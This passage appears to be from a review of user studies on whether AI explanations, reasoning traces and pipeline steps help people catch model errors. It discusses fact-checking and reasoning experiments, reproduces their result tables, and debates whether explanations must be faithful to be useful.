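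In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a related skill, identifying which steps in a piece of reasoning influenced later ones. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model write a chosen later sentence again. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each question, they chose which of four marked earlier sentences would change the later sentence if removed, and they could see how the changed sentence would begin.

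Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a choice, that choice was right only 40% of the time. A background in science or experience with AI made no clear difference. Participants' accuracy depended on the model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning, but their test covers a narrow kind of influence. It shows which sentence changes the next bit of text when removed with everything else left in place, not which sentence the final answer needed. In one problem, a man runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally pick the sentence that repeats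 the distance, but removing that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the problem also gave the distance. The test still gives developers good reason not to assume that a reader can pick out the step that mattered in a chain of reasoning. The ratings that Tutek and colleagues collected support the same caution, since they barely correlated with the measured importance of the steps.

### Retrieved passages compared with a written explanation

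A fact-checking pipeline can show its user the passages it retrieved, the explanation it generated from them, or both. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested these options on 80 people recruited online, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims written to be hard to check. For each claim, GPT-3.5 generated a verdict and an explanation from ten Wikipedia passages. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

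People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim and reading the explanation took 1.0, so on average the explanation looks like the better choice. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether GPT-3.5's explanation was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
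|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing the passages alongside the wrong explanation did not produce a statistically significant improvement, although people spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages. Asking GPT-3.5 to argue both sides reduced over-reliance, but made people less accurate on claims where the single explanation would have been right.

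With a better model, average accuracy could hide this problem. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, they would do better on average with the explanation than with the passages whenever the explanation was right more than about 70% of the time. A modern system should easily be right more often than that, but its users would still do worse than chance on the claims it got wrong.

Kim and colleagues separated explanations from links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. They chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, which is why participants often accepted the wrong answers more readily than the right ones:

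| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the assistant, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful anyway.

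Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. A visible contradiction in an explanation can therefore help people catch an error.

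### Reasoning shown to users

Unlike retrieved passages, written reasoning often gives readers nothing to check the answer against, especially when they couldn't do the task alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied such readers by asking high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a demanding engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The five groups had 25 people each. The last column gives the share of responses in which people found the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

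| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | |
| DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The abstract describes the reasoning as persuasive but not informative, saying it made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, but the table doesn't support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy of 60.4% equaled that of the group who saw arguments on both sides. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the one-sided argument, by four points, and fell by seven points with arguments on both sides. Both changes are too small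 to rely on with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group.

People rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, and the text DeepSeek-R1 produced on the way to that answer the least helpful. Yet the one-sided arguments could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

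In both of these experiments, the errors were in the system's answers. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put errors into the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people read one short social scenario with a picture, a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in it was acceptable, and the model's verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

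| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the question prompted people to look for errors. Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and they were also the most common ones the team found in six models' reasoning when none had been planted.

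Unfaithful reasoning also often misleads by leaving something out. Park and colleagues removed steps that the argument needed, so a careful reader could in principle notice the gap. But if the decision stage relied on the clerk's status line and its reasoning mentioned only the letter, every sentence could be true and the argument would have no gap to notice.

People who reported a planted error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, so Park and colleagues go too far in describing trust as decoupled from error detection. Trust was much more closely related to agreement with the verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. Trust and error detection diverged more clearly when the tone of the reasoning changed. With confident wording, 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording, but average trust was 2.70 for both. (These figures appear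 to include reasoning without planted errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms.) A developer who only surveyed users about their trust would have missed this drop.

### People working with a real pipeline

Few controlled studies show people the steps of a working multi-stage pipeline. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using a fact-checking system called ProgramFC. GPT-3.5 split each claim into three smaller facts, a search program retrieved Wikipedia passages for each, and another model judged each fact from its passages. The system then combined the three judgments into a verdict on the whole claim.

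The 233 participants checked ten claims. They gave their own answer first, then saw the system's verdict and could change their minds. The system was wrong about three of the claims, and in each of those at least one of its intermediate judgments was wrong too. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the three facts and the system's judgments of them. The other two groups had to judge the three facts themselves before seeing the system's steps, and one of these also rated how useful each passage was. Averaging the scores for the individual claims gives:

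| Group | All ten claims | Seven claims with a right verdict | Three claims with a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 70.7% | 86.5% | 34.0% |
| Verdict and the system's steps | 67.3% | 85.7% | 24.4% |
| Judged the facts first | 66.1% | 79.7% | 34.4% |
| Judged the facts and rated the passages | 61.8% | 74.4% | 32.2% |

Showing the steps made people less accurate, and nearly all of the loss came from claims the system got wrong. The wrong steps seem to have made the verdict more convincing, when they should have warned people about it. He and colleagues also measured how well people stuck to a correct first answer when the system disagreed with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, this fell from 0.73 to 0.47 when people saw the steps. That drop is better evidence of over-reliance than the overall rate of agreement with the system, which rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. He and colleagues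 call that rise significant in the text, but their table of tests does not list it as a difference.

He et al. suggest that working through the facts first can help when the system's advice is misleading. It helped compared with only reading the steps, but not compared with seeing no steps. On one of the three claims it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 25.8%, and on another it lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 14.5%. People who judged the intermediate facts most accurately also did best on the whole claims, scoring 70% against 58% for the rest. But they may just have been better fact-checkers, and they did no better than the group that saw only the verdict.

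ProgramFC's verdict came from the judgments that people saw, so at that last stage the steps were the real basis of the decision. People who read them still caught fewer of its errors, so faithful steps are evidently not enough to help people catch errors. But the study included only three wrong verdicts, all from older models, and participants could not correct a judgment and watch the verdict change. Participants in the *AI Chains* study could do that, but their ratings don't show whether it helped them catch wrong results. The six-person study of death investigation reports did not isolate the effect of the retrieved sentences.

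All the larger experiments recruited people online. Professionals who code reports every day might check the steps more skillfully, or might stop reading them after seeing many correct ones.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be faithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the explanations models write for their own decisions are faithful, but think such explanations can still be valuable if they help people make better decisions and take effective action. They call this *actionability*. In their view, people should treat such an explanation as an argument to weigh, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. A medical system could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

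The experiments give this view some support. When GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, people who read its arguments for both sides did much better than those who read that explanation. Si and colleagues had asked GPT-3.5 to argue each side regardless of its own verdict, so the arguments did not describe how it had reached that verdict. Similarly, if the log lists the letter of 3 April as giving a leaving date, the housing officer can open the letter and check. Whether the model used the letter does not affect whether the tenant gave notice.

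Someone who wants to change the system's decision, however, needs to know what caused it. Suppose the pipeline answers no because the cover sheet reads "Status: no notice received", but its written reason is that the letter gives no clear date. The tenant sends a clearer letter and the office runs the file again, but the answer is still no because the cover sheet has not changed. Similarly, when Somov and colleagues corrected models' checklists, the grades often did not change.

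Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. This is in tension with their suggestion that people could use models' explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, where an unfaithful explanation does the most harm. They also consider the usual faithfulness tests unsuitable for these explanations. If so, a tenant or regulator has no established way to know which explanations are safe to act on. Their proposal is strongest where a person makes the decision and can check the stated reasons against the file.

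An experiment could measure how much faithfulness matters to people who contest decisions. Researchers would show two groups the same wrong decisions. One group would see steps that interventions had shown to affect the decisions, and the other would see equally convincing steps that had no effect. Both groups would then try to fix the decisions by correcting a step or supplying new evidence. None of the studies above made this comparison.
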